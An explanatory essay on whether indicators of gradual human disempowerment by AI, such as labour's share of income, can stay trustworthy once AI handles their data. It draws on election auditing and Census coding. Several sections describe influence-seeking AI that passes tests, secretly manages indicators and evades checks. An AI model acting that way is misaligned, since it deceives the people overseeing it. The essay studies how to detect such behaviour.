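# Whether any indicator of AI disempowerment can stay outside AI mediation for long

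## The indicators, the path from event to judgement, and the argument

An indicator of AI disempowerment is an observable quantity or event that people use as evidence of how much influence humans still have as AI systems do more of the work and make more of the decisions. Examples include labour's share of national income and the proportion of important decisions that people make themselves, which is much harder to measure. Researchers who fear a slow loss of human influence want indicators because no single event would mark such a loss. One objection to relying on indicators is that none can stay trustworthy for long, because AI systems will eventually collect, analyse, spread and explain the data, and capable systems could then control what the indicators show.

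### What disempowerment means

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the slow form of AI disempowerment. It defines humans as disempowered once they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". That definition also covers a sudden takeover, but the paper is about the gradual case, which it argues can happen without a scheming AI or a leap in capability.

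Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve human wants partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has more reason to keep them educated and productive than a state funded by oil, which can more easily ignore its citizens. If AI systems take over the work, this dependence on people ends, and people lose leverage even where each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

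Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and purchasing power, and perhaps grow richer, but lose influence. Labour's share of output falls towards zero, machines make more of the economic decisions, and elections continue while politicians rely on AI systems for what laws to enact and how to word them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or they live under laws too complex for any human to follow. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways livelier than ever but remain marginal in the states around them.

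Relative disempowerment is harder to measure than a harm like hunger, which people can recognise without statistics. A comfortable population may need statistics to notice that it is losing its say in its own affairs, since growth and visible prosperity can hide the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people could remain numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, after losing their effective influence. It adds that any assessment of how much influence remains involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Some disagreement over the indicator's reading would therefore remain even if no AI system handled the data.

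### Which indicators people have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of their three systems. For the economy, they start with labour's share of GDP and want a separate AI share, distinct from both labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, how much AI spending no human supervises, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and industries built around people. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content that humans rather than AI create, the prevalence and depth of personal relationships between people and AIs, and changes in how culture passes from person to person. They also want tests of how well frontier models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies.

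The proposed political measures include the complexity of legislation (as a stand-in for whether a human can understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security forces, and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. Because trouble in one system can spread to others, the proposal also includes early warnings of feedback loops between systems and tracking of how much AI takes part in activities, such as lobbying, that turn economic power into political power.

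They concede at the outset that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" against which to measure how well the system serves people. A thermometer maker can check a thermometer against boiling water, but nobody can check an economic indicator against an economy that serves human interests perfectly. It can therefore be hard to tell whether the indicator has drifted or the economy has.

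*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already gathers measures of AI's influence over important social functions and presents them as a way to follow gradual disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposals of this kind do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everybody has AI write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will think they have gained. The post suggests interpreting adoption figures more carefully, for instance by interviewing people who use AI in a given trade. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question.

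The objection seems right. High AI use doesn't prove that people have lost influence, because adoption counts measure how much AI there is, while influence depends on whether people could still refuse it, correct it or do without it. A high count of human decisions has the same weakness as proof of influence, since an official who approves every AI recommendation unread will appear in the statistics as a human decision-maker.

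*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks beyond adoption to the content of conversations. It is the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment patterns in real exchanges with AI assistants. The researchers found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word, and users treating the assistant as an authority figure. Conversations with the potential to disempower also became more common over time in user feedback data, for reasons that remain uncertain. The researchers studied individuals in particular situations because that scope is tractable, but a society could lose control of its institutions without any sign of it in its citizens' conversations with AI.

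### Labour's share of income, from payroll to public opinion

Labour's share of income makes a good running example because it is an old, official, quarterly statistic that bears directly on who commands resources. In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of American workers came to 49.6% of gross domestic income (the sum of what workers, businesses and others in the economy earn), down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. Justin Lahart reported both figures in a *Wall Street Journal* article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. On the same definition, the annual share fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 51.4% in 2024 and 50.9% in 2025, according to *Shares of gross domestic income*, a data series on FRED, a website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

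Another official series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, stood at 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). That series uses a different definition, so the gap between 52.9% and 49.6% is not a fall over one summer.

The labour share counts as evidence about human influence because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, consumers get their money mainly by doing useful work, and without money they cannot influence the economy through spending. The evidence is imperfect because much of the income that does not go to employees goes to business owners, who are also people and include workers whose retirement accounts have risen with the stock market. A falling labour share can therefore mean that influence is moving from some humans to others. The separate AI share that Kulveit and colleagues want might help to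 distinguish this from influence moving to AI.

A wage payment passes through four stages before it informs a citizen's opinion about human influence: recording, analysis, dissemination and interpretation. Recording begins when an employer pays somebody and enters the payment in its books, and some of those entries are then reported to the government. Late reports impair the later stages. The federal shutdown of October and November 2025 delayed many of the main data sources for the national accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a statistics agency in the Commerce Department, had to base its initial estimate for that year's third quarter on a mix of data and methods it normally uses for two separate rounds of estimates, according to the technical notes in its news release.

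The agency's statisticians then sum and classify the data, and their rules affect the result. Many highly paid partners in law firms, hedge funds and private-equity firms draw their income from "pass-through" businesses, which pass their profits to owners, who pay the tax on them instead. The Commerce Department counts that income as profit. As more companies organised themselves this way, the rule pushed the measured labour share down even if nobody's work changed. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, who raised the point with Lahart, thinks it explains only part of the decline. The results also depend on inputs from other agencies. The latest revision to US growth, from 3.4% to 4.3%, came largely from software prices that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026).

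The finding then reaches the public through news coverage, which can introduce errors. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) opens with growth, and Lahart's article on the workers' share followed about a week later. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) took the number from him. Its headline refers to gross domestic product instead of gross domestic income, though the article explains that the two are usually very close. It also says the federal data came out on a Thursday, when the agency had released them on Wednesday 25 November. An opinion piece at the same outlet, *The Billionaires Won* (2026), gives the quarter's 49.6% as the figure for "last year". It also puts the 1929 share at 49.5%, so readers would be wrong to take "the first time since 1929" to mean the first time on record. These mistakes are small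 and anyone could correct them from the agency's tables, but a larger error in Lahart's article would have spread just as easily.

The labour share is weakest at interpretation, because a citizen could accept the 49.6% figure and still not know whether it has anything to do with AI. Lahart's article lists cheap computing, globalisation, the rise of very large and productive "superstar" firms, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital among the causes economists have proposed. Gould's main explanation is that workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thinks AI could already be playing a role, because it can perform some tasks that highly paid people used to do. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, is more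 sceptical and holds that the economy's productivity gains so far predate AI.

### The argument and where it comes from

None of these troubles needed an AI system. The argument against trusting indicators of disempowerment adds AI to each stage and draws a much darker conclusion:

1. An indicator informs a public only after passing every stage: recording, analysis, dissemination and interpretation.
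2. Cost and competition bring AI into each stage.
3. An AI system at a stage can alter what passes through it without the people who rely on it being able to tell.
4. Sufficiently capable systems that gain from good readings will do so.

Therefore no indicator stays trustworthy for long.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. People learn some things without statistics. Someone who loses a job, for example, knows it at once. But no one can tell from personal experience how a whole country's income is divided.

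Premise 2 rests on the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, an AI system costs little to copy while a human expert takes years to train, and governments want faster and cheaper administration. Statistical offices and newsrooms probably face the same pressure. Distrust of AI may not protect them either. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, expects that people will hear about the biases of AI systems and sometimes notice them, but still find these systems the most trustworthy source available to almost everybody. He compares them to Wikipedia, which he considers obviously biased on many political topics but still the best source for most readers. His expectation supports premise 2 but slightly weakens premise 3, since people can discount a bias they have noticed.

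The other two premises have an older source. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, already contains much of the argument. Christiano starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and the goals people actually have. For example, a fall in reported crimes is easier to measure than a fall in crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than effective control over resources. Trial and error works well for the easily measured goals. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measured result.

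People will try to harness this power, he thinks, by building proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies will stop tracking those things. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. In his examples, police forces first reduce complaints by preventing crime and later by suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an impact. The investor example should worry anyone who takes comfort from human ownership of capital when labour's share falls, because ownership figures would still show the investors as wealthy.

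Christiano then applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and the system as a whole is optimising easily measured goals, one of which is to "appear to be prosperous". In this story, enough optimisers, each pursuing a simple target, keep the indicators favourable while the conditions they are meant to measure change, without anyone having to intend a deception.

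In the second half of his essay, the manager is an AI system that seeks influence. Training may produce such systems, and they would perform well on whatever test people set, because performing well is how to gain influence. Christiano calls the defences against them "immune systems" and says that they depend on "some kind of epistemic advantage", meaning that the defenders must understand more than the systems they police. Once machines out-think people, the defences must be automated too, and they then come under the same pressure towards influence-seeking. Premise 3 is this loss of advantage at one stage of an indicator.

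The two halves put different indicators at risk. If the danger is blind optimisation, the indicators that people are rewarded for improving, such as profits, growth or customer satisfaction, should become unreliable first. Labour's share of national income may be fairly safe, because few people are paid to raise it. A system that sought influence for itself would have a reason to manage any indicator likely to provoke a human response, whether or not anyone was rewarded for improving it. *What failure looks like* is an informal scenario and offers no measurements to decide between these possibilities. Christiano says he does not know how often influence-seeking would arise, and he grants that people will be able to repair failing proxies for a while.

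### What follows from which premises

Premises 1 and 2 on their own support only the weak conclusion that no indicator is wholly free of AI. This could become true fairly soon without much harm. Statisticians have relied on software for decades, and that has not made the national accounts worthless.

The strong conclusion is that no indicator is informative, meaning that a good reading is as likely after people have lost their influence as before. It follows from the weak conclusion only if premises 3 and 4 both hold. If premise 4 fails, AI systems at the various stages make mistakes no one can spot but have no tendency to make things look better than they are. The indicator gets noisier, and perhaps biased in ways that call for caution, but a large enough change would still tend to show. If premise 3 fails instead, systems that gain from good readings try to alter them, and people find out.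 The reading is no longer reliable, but the attempt is itself rather strong evidence about who is in charge.

The four premises establish the strong conclusion only if premises 3 and 4 are read in their demanding versions. Premise 4 has to mean that the systems succeed nearly every time and at nearly every indicator that matters, because a few bad readings that slip through would be hard to explain away. Premise 3 has to mean that alteration always goes unnoticed, not just that it *can*.

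The labour share shows no sign of such management at the end of 2026. Its latest reading is unflattering, an official agency supplied the data, and newspapers covered it prominently. This counts against the claim that indicators have already failed, but it has little bearing on premise 4, which concerns systems more capable than those now used in the national accounts.

### How long is "for long"?

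A smoke alarm has to work until people have heard it and left the building, and what happens to it afterwards is of no great interest. An indicator of disempowerment has a similar job, except that people would go on needing it while they act, to see whether the remedy works. Let *t*<sub>m</sub> be the time until AI systems can manage the indicator without anyone noticing, *t*<sub>n</sub> the time people need to notice a loss of influence and agree that it is real, and *t*<sub>a</sub> the time they then need to act. The indicator lasts long enough if

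*t*<sub>m</sub> > *t*<sub>n</sub> + *t*<sub>a</sub>.

For the labour share, part of *t*<sub>n</sub> is easy to state. The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September. The agency's first estimate, in October, had no figure for gross domestic income. The income data appeared on 25 November, eight weeks after the quarter ended, and a further estimate is due on 23 December. But one quarter is too little to judge by. The annual share fell by 2.1 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, so even a modest trend took four years of data to show. The longer decline began in the 1970s, and economists still disagree about its causes. A figure therefore takes about two months, a trend takes years, and an agreed explanation can take decades. An indicator that stayed reliable for another five years would provide many quarterly figures, but it would be useless for a judgement that had to wait decades for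 an agreed explanation.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the delay does so much harm. It describes control as a repeating loop of sensing the state of the world, deciding and intervening. The four stages of an indicator together make up a society's sensing. The paper counts lagging indicators as a failure of sensing, alongside distortion and breakdown, so on this view even an accurate figure fails if it arrives too late.

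*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. The deadline for acting is therefore when those means disappear, which could be well after the loss of influence begins. Nobody knows when that would be, and Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the open research questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decrease so subtly that people don't notice until they have already ceded authority. Christiano doubts that there need be any one moment when a consensus recognises that things have gone wrong. If he is right, *t*<sub>n</sub> has no clear upper limit, and even a very durable indicator might not last long enough.

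There is a case for a shorter *t*<sub>n</sub>. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and resist, often well before the evidence is complete. Similarly, Jason Draho of UBS Global Wealth Management told Lahart that if the labour share keeps falling sharply, "politics start to push back". A society that reacts early needs less from its indicators. However, Jedlička illustrates how interpretation drives events with a bank run, in which depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. The quality of an early reaction depends on people's beliefs, which they form at the stage of interpretation, where AI will also be at work if premise 2 holds.

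## What it means for an indicator to be outside AI mediation

If premise 2 holds, AI systems will soon be involved in some step between almost any event and the public's judgement of it. Whether any indicator would still be outside AI mediation depends on what "outside" means. The word has at least three senses, and an indicator can be outside in one sense but not in another.

### Three senses of "outside"

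An indicator is *AI-free* if no AI system carries out or shapes any of its four stages. This condition is strict, because a single AI-written news summary means the indicator is no longer AI-free for anyone who relies on that summary.

An indicator is *checkable* if AI carries out or shapes at least one stage, but people are likely to detect, without relying on AI, any alteration there large enough to change the reading.

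An indicator is *error-independent* if learning that AI-mediated sources are wrong about something does not change the probability that the indicator is also wrong about it.

Suppose a town counts its ballots by hand and the clerk posts the tally on the town hall door, but nearly everybody learns the result from an AI summary. AI is involved in spreading the result, but anyone can check the summary against the posted tally. If the clerk instead reads the tally to the AI system and throws the paper away, nobody can check the summary, even though people did all the counting. Now suppose an AI-driven scanner counts every ballot in another town and the officials keep the paper ballots. AI is far more involved in that result, but people can still check it by recounting the ballots.

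An indicator produced without AI can still share AI's errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasts of three older AI models with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Before ChatGPT came out, people's errors already resembled the models' in topic and direction (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). Spiro attributes this to the models having picked up human biases from human writing.

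An indicator can be inaccurate even if its errors are independent of an AI's, as a coin toss would be. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 lay people and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The images were of the kind used in legal disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts. People's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models' errors, but on images from the two strongest generators people were right 48.5% and 51.0% of the time, no better than guessing.

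Error independence matters most when somebody wants a second opinion. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) set out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* Two unrelated checkers who each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured error correlations on judgements about AI safety and found 0.41 between people and an AI model, against 0.60 between two AI models. If those values carried over, a person and an AI would together miss 4.7 faults in a hundred, and two AIs 6.4. A person is the better second checker, but far from an unrelated one.

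Other measurements also suggest that a second AI adds little. In Spiro's study, the three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer, so better models may make worse cross-checks on each other. People who work separately may also make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 independently written programs did not fail independently, and concludes that independence has to be measured for each pair of checkers. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a person who repeats an AI system's check shares no model or tools with it, but may still fail on the same hard cases.

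Premise 2 is a problem only for AI-free indicators. The strong conclusion, that no indicator is informative, also requires ruling out the checkable ones, which is the purpose of premise 3.

### Software independence

Election specialists faced a version of this problem twenty years ago. Many American counties had bought touchscreen voting machines that kept votes only in electronic memory. A bug or a malicious change in the software could alter the result without leaving a trace. Proving such complex programs correct would have cost more than election budgets allowed.

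Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a criterion that avoids the need for such a proof. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The software may even produce the wrong winner, as long as people can find out. The published version, Rivest (2008), *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, suggests a thought experiment in which a system is software-dependent if someone who secretly replaced all of its software could change the result without fear of discovery.

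Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Testing the machines is a poor substitute, because malicious code may be able to recognise a test and work correctly until it ends. Testing can also miss accidental faults. Rivest and Wack describe a system that lost 4,400 votes because it could hold only 3,000, when officials expected it to hold 10,000. They think trial runs alongside the election would probably have missed the problem.

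Software independence has a strong and a weak form. Both let people detect a wrong result, but only the strong form lets them recover the right one without rerunning the election. A paper trail may provide either. If the law accepts the paper as the official ballot, a recount settles who won, but if the paper serves only to expose errors, the election may have to be rerun.

"Undetectable" also needs a careful definition. In *A Declaration of Software Independence*, Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system is software-independent only relative to the checks people can carry out legally and within their budget. They describe a voting system with a weak audit, in which officials compare one random ballot with its scan. If software altered 1% of the scans, the audit would have a 1% chance of detecting it. That system meets the definition read literally, so their stricter version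 requires the chance of catching a wrong result to exceed a chosen level. They assume an attacker who knows the audit plan in advance but not its random draws. They also distinguish a verifiable system from a verified election, because paper records give no protection unless someone checks them.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit is the usual way to check an election result against the paper ballots, and it has a large, known chance of correcting the result if it is wrong. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*.

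1. Officials establish that the paper trail is complete and that nobody has altered it. Without this, the audit "might be mere theater".
2. They draw up a manifest, a list of how many ballots each box or batch holds, and compare its total with the reported number of votes.
3. They fix the risk limit, which is the largest chance they will accept that the audit stops early although the reported winner really lost.
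4. They draw ballots at random, and people read each one.
5. If the sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner, they stop. Otherwise they draw more, if necessary until they have counted every ballot by hand, and the hand count then replaces the machine's result.

The arithmetic in the fifth step can be very simple. For example, the winner might have a reported 60% of the valid votes, and the audit might have a risk limit of 10%. In one version of the audit, officials start with the number 1 and draw ballots. They multiply the number by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each valid vote for anybody else. They can stop once the number passes 9.9, and fourteen winning ballots in a row would bring it to 10.15. If it falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots. Most audits need more than fourteen draws, and the number of draws depends mainly on the margin and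 very little on how many people voted.

The fourth step uses dice. In Pennsylvania in 2023, state officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania's election audit starts with a roll of the dice* (2023). They entered the digits as a "seed" into a program that listed the batches for people to tally by hand. Colorado also uses 20 rolls, in a public ceremony, and *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) explains that anyone who knows the seed can rerun the published formula and confirm the list.

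Using a computer to pick the sample of ballots to check adds another piece of software to trust. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) notes that malicious software that knew the sample in advance could confine its false entries to ballots nobody was going to look at. If the sample is picked by rolling dice, everybody in the room can see that neither the officials nor the machine chose the number. Arel Cordero found while working on selection methods, however, that some officials disliked dice because of their association with gambling.

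The timing of a random draw matters as much as its randomness. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) requires officials to publish the results and the electronic vote records before anyone rolls the dice, so that the software's output is already fixed. Officials must also draw only once. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) consider an owner of 1,000 records, ten of them bad, who must disclose a random tenth. An honest draw misses all ten bad records with probability 0.35. If the owner can secretly draw five times and show only the best sample, that probability rises to 0.88.

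### Putting AI in the place of software

The definition also applies beyond voting machines. Jamroga and colleagues use "software" for whatever part of the system people do not want to have to rely on, and an AI system that classifies payroll data is such a part. Under the adapted criterion, an indicator is checkable at a given stage if an unnoticed change or error in the AI at that stage cannot cause an undetectable change in the reading. People need three things to meet this criterion.

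An audit needs a record that a human can read, made before the AI stage and kept where the AI cannot change it. For labour's share of income, this might be employers' own pay records, which exist before any statistical agency's system sorts them. The records must also be complete. Karamuk and colleagues stress that a random sample shows the quality of the records in the pool but not whether any are missing. In Rivest's electoral example, if an electronic poll book is the only record of who turned up to vote, even a careful count of the ballots cannot show whether their number is right. An audit of payroll data would likewise need a list of employers that the AI system had not compiled.

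Officials need to select records for checking in a way that the AI system cannot predict or influence. Some current methods for checking AI work would fail this test. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies tasks in which a model labels data, such as the political leaning of news articles, and people verify some of the labels. Using the model's stated confidence to decide which labels to verify saves much human effort, and it is sensible when the model is merely fallible. But a system hiding an alteration could report high confidence in it to avoid a check. To guard against this, officials have to choose what to check with dice or something similar. If AI runs every computer, even the program that expands a seed into a long list is suspect. Officials could then roll for each record separately, which is slow but needs no computer.

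Such indicators also need people who can read the record and who do read it. How many people should be able to is partly a political question. After Germany used paperless voting machines in 2005, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special expert knowledge. The court ruled that neither a display telling voters their ballots had been registered nor a printed summary of the totals was enough, and that official testing of the machines could not make up for the lack. No statistic, including the national accounts, has to meet a standard that high. But if only a few specialists can check an indicator, everyone else has to trust those specialists instead of AI.

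The difference between strong and weak forms matters more for indicators than for elections, because nobody can rerun the third quarter of 2026 the way officials can rerun a vote. If the pay records survive, statisticians who discover a fault in the labour share can recompute it. Otherwise, people know only that the published figure was wrong. Even then, if alterations consistently made the figure look better, that would be evidence about the systems responsible for them.

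### Where premise 3 fails and where it holds

A local election in Merced, California, in November 2011 shows how premise 3, that AI can alter a stage unnoticed, can be false. The county's voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so officials scanned all 7,120 and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to interpret the images. They put the software's readings on a website before the audit so that nobody could change them afterwards. Four people each contributed two digits to the seed used to select ballots at random. The auditors then read 198 of the paper ballots, and every one matched the software's reading.

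The audit would have worked nearly as well if Wang's program had been a far more capable system with an interest in who became mayor. The program would still have had to record its reading of every ballot before it could know which ones people would pull for the sample. Enough false readings to change the winner would probably have shown up in that sample, whether or not the auditors understood how the program worked.

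That is a substantial exception to premise 3, and it also bears on Christiano's worry about losing the epistemic advantage. A hand check needs only a much smaller advantage, which is that the people know what is on the paper and the system does not know how the dice will land.

The same method can protect part of the dissemination stage. Readers can compare a news story about the labour share with the agency's table, as long as the table reaches them by a route that no AI controls.

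Premise 3 does hold, however, where AI makes the original record. Paperless voting machines had a similar problem because they stored the only record of each voter's choice, which left nothing to compare it with. If an AI system interviews people for a survey and writes down their answers, auditors have no separate record to check its file against. They could make a second record by reinterviewing some of the people, but memories fade and some events can't be observed again.

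It also holds where a record exists but people can no longer judge it. The volunteers in the study by Tan and colleagues could see the photographs but could not tell which were real. An auditor who receives photographs as proof of deliveries or damage has the same problem, unless somebody can vouch for their source. The AI models also failed on most of the hardest images, detecting on average only 5.9% of those from one leading generator.

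At the interpretation stage, there is often no original to compare with. A similar problem arises in voting, where a machine might nudge voters by showing one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. Rivest placed this outside software independence because there is no correct vote until the voter has chosen. Similarly, there is no original record of what a fall in the labour share means. People can check that an AI summary gives the right percentage, but they can't audit its explanation of the cause by sampling records at random.

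### When the checkers take advice from AI

People who carry out a hand check may consult AI too. An auditor might ask an assistant how to read a smudged mark, whether three mismatches in two hundred are normal, or whether the check is worth doing. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who treats AI advice as independent of what they already know counts any overlapping evidence twice, and the resulting error grows with the overlap. An auditor who learned from AI-written guidance what a normal error rate is, and then asks an AI whether this one is normal, mistakes one opinion for two. Spiro looked for AI errors spreading into human forecasts after ChatGPT's release and found no detectable effect, but the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

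But the check requires very little of the people who do it. In Merced, they had to see whether a ballot showed a vote for Stan Thurston or Bill Blake and whether the file agreed, which nobody needs advice to do. Lindeman and Stark propose that officials settle the rules for reading doubtful marks before the audit begins, and observers can easily redo the sums with a pencil. An AI system could corrupt such a check through advice alone only by convincing a room of people, some of whom want the other candidate to win, that a ballot shows something it plainly doesn't.

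I think the reply works for ballots and for any record where the comparison is about as plain. It is weaker when the comparison requires judgement. An auditor can confirm how much a law partner received, but whether that counts as pay or profit depends on convention, which an AI adviser could influence. The share of decisions made by people is even harder to check, because a signature on file doesn't show whether the official read the case.

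The reply fails altogether for people who cannot read the record unaided. Rivest and Wack conceded that a voting system that is software-independent for most voters may not be for a blind voter, who may need software to read the printed ballot back. A public that relied on AI to read its laws or company accounts would be in the same position, even if every page were authentic and open to inspection.

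Somebody must also decide what to do about a mismatch. A risk-limiting audit sets the rule in advance: if the evidence is weak, officials must check more ballots, continuing to a full count if necessary. Few statistical offices have a comparable rule for their indicators. Without one, people who find a discrepancy have to argue about whether it matters, and an AI adviser may well mislead them on that question even if it could not have misled them about what the paper records show.

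## How AI enters the collection and analysis of indicators

According to premise 2, cost and competition will bring AI into every stage of an indicator. Labour statistics provide a fairly good test of this for the first two stages, recording and analysis, because statistical offices publish a lot about their methods. These offices ask people what they do for a living, and people answer in their own words. A person or a program then has to match each answer to a code from an official list of occupations or industries. Offices need these codes to work out, for example, how many paralegals a country has and what they earn.

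The labour share hardly depends on these codes, because it counts wages whatever the job is called, but other indicators depend on them heavily. Anyone tracking which occupations shrink as AI takes over their tasks has to trust that each worker is in the right category. So does anyone comparing AI-heavy industries with industries built around people, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

### How the Census Bureau codes jobs

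The American Community Survey, a large household survey run by the US Census Bureau, asks for the name of a person's employer, the kind of business, and the person's main occupation and most important duties. The Bureau has to code more than two million of these cases a year. Until 2012, clerks at its National Processing Center reviewed every case, according to *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026).

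To save money, the Bureau then brought in a program that compared the answers with a dictionary of phrases from clerks' earlier decisions. Where several codes fitted, the program used logistic regression to estimate how likely each was to be right. If the estimate for either the industry or the occupation fell below about 88%, a clerk coded both. Around 70% of cases still went to a clerk.

In late 2025 the Bureau began using a new system built on Llama, an open-source language model from Meta. Llama converts all of a person's written answers together into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. One component uses that list to score every industry code, and another uses it to score every occupation code. Both can choose only from the Bureau's existing codes, so the system cannot invent one. Coding industry and occupation together also helps, because someone employed by a hospital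 is more likely to have a healthcare job, and a registered nurse probably works in the healthcare industry. Contractors trained the system on answers from 2024 that clerks had already coded, and later added selected cases from 2023 and some that had caused problems.

The system gives a probability with each code, and the Bureau accepts the code without review if the probability is at least 0.82. At that threshold about 6% of the results are wrong, and 6% is also the highest error rate the Bureau allows its clerks. A higher threshold would reduce errors but create more work for clerks.

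With the new system, the share of cases coded automatically rose from 54% to 70% for industry and from 43% to 68% for occupation. Clerks had been getting any case where either code was in doubt, so the share coded automatically on both matters most for them. That share rose from 28% to 52%, and clerks now receive about 500,000 fewer cases a year, a drop of 32%.

Nothing in this account suggests that the new system distorts the survey, and it may well handle misspellings and unusual job titles better than the old dictionary did. Its dependence on clerks may be a problem, though. Beckhusen and colleagues note that such a system needs a lot of well-coded training data and can be less reliable for new occupations. Those occupations are where an indicator of AI's effect on work most needs to be accurate. Clerks now see just under half the cases, mostly ones that are hard for the model. Unless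 the Bureau also sends them some easy ones, it will have few new human codes for checking whether the model is still right about the other half.

### How a series can move while every record looks right

A 6% error rate measures how often codes are wrong but not the direction of the errors. Suppose a country has a million bookkeeping clerks, who earn $45,000 on average, and a million accountants, who earn $85,000. AI takes over much of the data entry, and many clerks now write that they "check invoices and reports prepared by software", as an accountant might. If the coding system counts 6% of the clerks as accountants but no accountants as clerks, and the miscoded clerks earn the average clerk's pay, the statistics will show 940,000 clerks and 1,060,000 accountants. Accountants' average pay will appear to fall to about $82,700.

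Nobody has changed jobs or taken a pay cut, but a reader would conclude that clerical work was shrinking while professional work grew and paid less. Only 3% of the two million codes are wrong, which is half the error rate the Bureau allows, and a supervisor who looked at any one of the errors would probably find it defensible.

More generally, let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the true numbers in two occupations, *q* the share of B's workers coded as A, and *r* the share of A's workers coded as B. The published number for A is then

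*n*<sub>A</sub> + *qn*<sub>B</sub> − *rn*<sub>A</sub>.

The errors cancel if *qn*<sub>B</sub> equals *rn*<sub>A</sub>, even if both are large. Human clerks can also err mostly in one direction, especially if they all follow the same manual, but their individual habits differ and will partly offset one another. With a single model, the same tendencies affect every case it codes.

A steady bias makes the level of the series wrong but leaves its movements roughly right, and people usually read an indicator for its movements. A change in the bias does more harm. It can happen because the office has installed a new model or because people have started to describe their work differently. The second cause is harder to notice, since it produces a smooth trend instead of a jump. *The Code Says 999999* makes the underlying point about industry codes, where a wrong code can't be spotted in the output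 file because it "looks like a valid code".

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had a fault of this kind that did not involve AI. According to ONS (2022), it began when the office moved to a new list of occupations and its surveys started to mishandle the extra details that decide between similar codes, such as whether a financial accountant at a coal mine is "qualified". The fault affected data from January 2021 onwards, and the office announced it in July 2022. Of the 412 detailed occupations on the list, 209 were at high risk, meaning the fault could have affected more than half of the cases in each.

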